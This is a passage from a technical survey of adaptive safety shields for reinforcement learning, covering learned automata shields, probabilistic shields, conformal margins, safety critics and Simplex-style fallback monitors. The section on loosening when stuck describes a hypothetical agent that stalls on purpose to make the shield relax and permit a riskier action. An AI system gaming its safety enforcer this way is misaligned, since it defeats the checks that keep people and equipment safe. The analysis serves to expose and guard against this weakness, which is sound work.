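A shield for a finite set of states needs a different kind of model. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start without any model in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. Their program records the agent's actions and what followed, and builds an automaton that reproduces these records. It merges histories that seem to lead to the same situation, so it can sometimes predict that an action is dangerous before the agent has tried it in that situation. It merges two histories only if they share a long enough continuation, to avoid blocking safe actions on too little evidence.

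This shield treats untried actions as safe, so it mostly tightens as the agent learns. If nothing in the shield's records resembles a danger, the agent must encounter that danger once before the shield can block it. Waga and colleagues show that safety holds in the limit, once the agent has explored every available action in long enough episodes. They also assume that the system behaves deterministically once the agent and its environment have chosen their moves.

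The method produced the fewest unsafe training episodes in all seven test tasks. In a racing game, the number fell by about 77% compared with training without a shield. In a grid shared with another robot, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the trained controller was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without the shield. The merging had probably ruled out some useful exploration. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%.

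*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The method counts transitions during training and turns the counts into a range for each probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from these ranges. Heck and colleagues' online shield also adds permissions between episodes, but it needs the exact probabilities from the start.

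Suppose an action's risk is estimated at 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and permits it. The robust shield can keep blocking the action indefinitely, because it prevents the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range. It blocks unmeasured actions in the same way as actions known to be dangerous.

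To escape this trap, the agent ignores the shield and takes a random action on 5% of steps. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one such step is more than 99%. So the method can't guarantee safety during learning, although in most of the five test environments it led to about as few violations as a shield that used the true probabilities.

The final policies weren't always safe either. In an aircraft task, the shield aimed for a risk of at most 5%, but the trained policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found a tolerable route early and measured it often, so that route's range was narrow. Safer routes that it had rarely tried had wide ranges and looked worse. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, updating the shield every 250 episodes produced a policy that was never unsafe but earned a reward of −2.32. Updating every 2,000 episodes raised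 the reward to 12.92, but the policy had an 8.2% chance of an unsafe episode. No update interval was best in every environment.

### Margins that follow recent errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin directly from past errors, much as Ray's calibration sets a judge's threshold from known violations. Like Ray's method, it requires new errors to resemble past ones, which may stop being true when the agent's policy changes.

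An adaptive version adjusts the margin after every step. For a target of 95%, Kushwaha and Biron use this rule during training:

- if the error exceeded the margin, add 0.95 × *g*
- otherwise, subtract 0.05 × *g*

Here *g* is a small step size. One miss widens the margin 19 times as much as one success narrows it, so the margin settles where about 1 error in 20 exceeds it. This kept violations to 2.4% of steps for the walking robot, compared with 31.9% under a fixed margin, and to 0% for the running robot, compared with 72.3%.

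The rule controls the long-run share of misses, but it can't guarantee against a miss at any particular step. If a floor suddenly becomes slippery, the margin widens only after misses have occurred.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies an adaptive margin to simulated robots whose mass, friction and other properties change between episodes. A program estimates the robot's current properties from its recent movements and predicts where each of several candidate actions would lead. The shield permits the candidates that remain safe after it subtracts the margin. If no candidate does, it executes the one with the best safety score.

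They prove a limit on the average share of steps with a violation:

- average violation rate ≤ δ + ε × (1 − δ)

Here δ is the target miss rate, set to 2%, and ε allows for steps on which the shield has no safe action. If ε is 5%, the limit is 6.9%. Even if ε is zero, a robot could violate the rule on 20 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The proof also assumes that the margin achieves its target miss rate.

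In tests with properties outside the training range, the full method generally combined good rewards with few violations, though each method was trained only three times. The full method needed 1,000 episodes of earlier data to train the predictor. Its safety guarantee holds only on average, both during learning and afterwards.

### Safety critics that adjust their own caution

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how much harm will follow an action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains one to overestimate the chance of failure, so the agent avoids doubtful actions. But if the critic overestimates the risk of every action, the agent learns little about which actions are safer.

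In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) concentrate the overestimation where the critic is uncertain, and double its weight where the predicted harm is above average. They measure uncertainty by how much a single example could change the network. They report about 40% fewer violations, with the average violation score falling from 9.50 to 6.01. But this result comes from one task, in which a simulated car pressed buttons among hazards, and the comparison was with an agent that had no safety constraint.

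Compared with an ordinary safety critic, the new one had a higher reward in five of six tasks, but its violation cost was lower in three and higher in the other three. In a harder version of the button task, the reward rose from 2.48 to 7.69 and the violation cost rose from 4.04 to 6.32. This critic guides training through a penalty and doesn't check each action before it takes effect, so it limits harm only on average.

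### Loosening when the agent gets stuck

The methods so far loosen an enforcer in response to evidence about safety. Jansen and colleagues' δ-shield also lowers δ when the agent's progress stalls, which helps if the agent is stuck because the shield is too cautious.

But an agent may also be stuck because the environment has become more dangerous. Suppose that on a busy day at the junction, with the detour closed, crossing at once carries a 10% risk and waiting first carries a 1% risk. A shield with δ = 0.5 permits only waiting. If the shield lowers δ to 0.1 because heavy traffic keeps the robot from making progress, it also permits crossing at once, even though the delay is no evidence that a 10% risk is acceptable.

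A learning agent can also exploit the rule. Crossing at once earns 10 points and waiting first earns 9. If the robot loses only half a point by standing still until the shield loosens, it can earn 9.5 by acting as if it were stuck. It can learn this from the reward alone, without understanding the shield. Since the δ-shield has no risk limit for the episode, the robot could do this at every junction.

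A safer version would respond to stalled progress by changing only how the agent uses a fixed risk budget, like the one in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield. When the budget ran out, the robot would have to stop or ask for help.

*A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024) uses a second learning agent to adjust the shield. To keep pressure to complete the task from influencing the adjustments, this supervisor isn't given the robot's destination. It learns to avoid collisions while keeping the shield's commands close to the robot's original commands. In simulation, the robot reached more goals than with ordinary shields and had fewer collisions than agents that relied only on learning to respect safety constraints.

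The robot's goal still puts some pressure on the supervisor, because the supervisor is trained to match the requests the robot makes to reach that goal. Dawood and colleagues also replaced the fixed minimum distance to obstacles with a penalty for getting close, so the shield no longer forbids collisions outright. Safety improves during learning but isn't guaranteed. Their main measure is goals reached per collision, which rates 100 goals with 10 collisions the same as 10 goals with 1, although few warehouse managers would accept the two as equal.

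### Returning to a stricter enforcer

An enforcer that has loosened needs a way to tighten again when its assumptions fail. Control engineers have long used the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. A monitor hands control to the simpler controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. The same arrangement can switch between a loose enforcer and a strict one.

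Between updates, Fisac and colleagues' program checks the model by comparing each new observation with the Gaussian process's prediction. If confidence in the model falls to a set minimum, the safe controller takes over early, while the drone is still well inside the safe set. Fisac and colleagues prove that this can keep the drone safe even if the model is wrong in places. The reachability method gives each state a worst-case safety margin, and states with the same margin form a contour. If the disturbance bound is correct everywhere on one contour, the safe controller can keep the drone inside it.

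They tested the monitor by turning on a fan that the drone had never encountered. With the monitor, the drone moved away from the disturbance. Without it, the drone could hit the ground, because the fan was stronger than the worst case its safe controller was designed to handle.

A monitor can make false interventions too. Suppose 5% of errors normally exceed the margin, and the monitor switches to the strict enforcer when at least 5 errors in a block of 20 steps exceed it. If the errors are independent and the robot takes 10 steps per second, chance alone will trigger about 5 switches an hour. Raising the threshold to 8 reduces this to about one every eight days. But if the model fails and half of all errors exceed the margin, a threshold of 8 has only an 87% chance of detecting the failure in the first block, compared with 99% for a threshold of 5.

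Switching back to the strict enforcer may also come too late. In the earlier example of a car driving towards a wall, the speed limit at a distance of 2 units was 2 on a calm day and 1.79 with the worst tailwind. If a loosened enforcer lets the car drive at 1.9 at that distance and the wind then rises to full strength, the car can't stop in time, however quickly the monitor reacts. To guarantee a safe switch, the loose enforcer must keep the car below 1.79 there, so it can't allow speeds that are safe only in calm weather. It can still intervene less often, for example by dropping an extra buffer.

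The fallback also needs enough physical power to recover. When Kushwaha and Biron made a simulated drone 5% heavier and kept the filter's usual margin, it fell below its minimum altitude in every three-dimensional test flight. Replacing the learned model with the benchmark's physical model of the normal drone made no difference. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half the extra thrust available for recovery.
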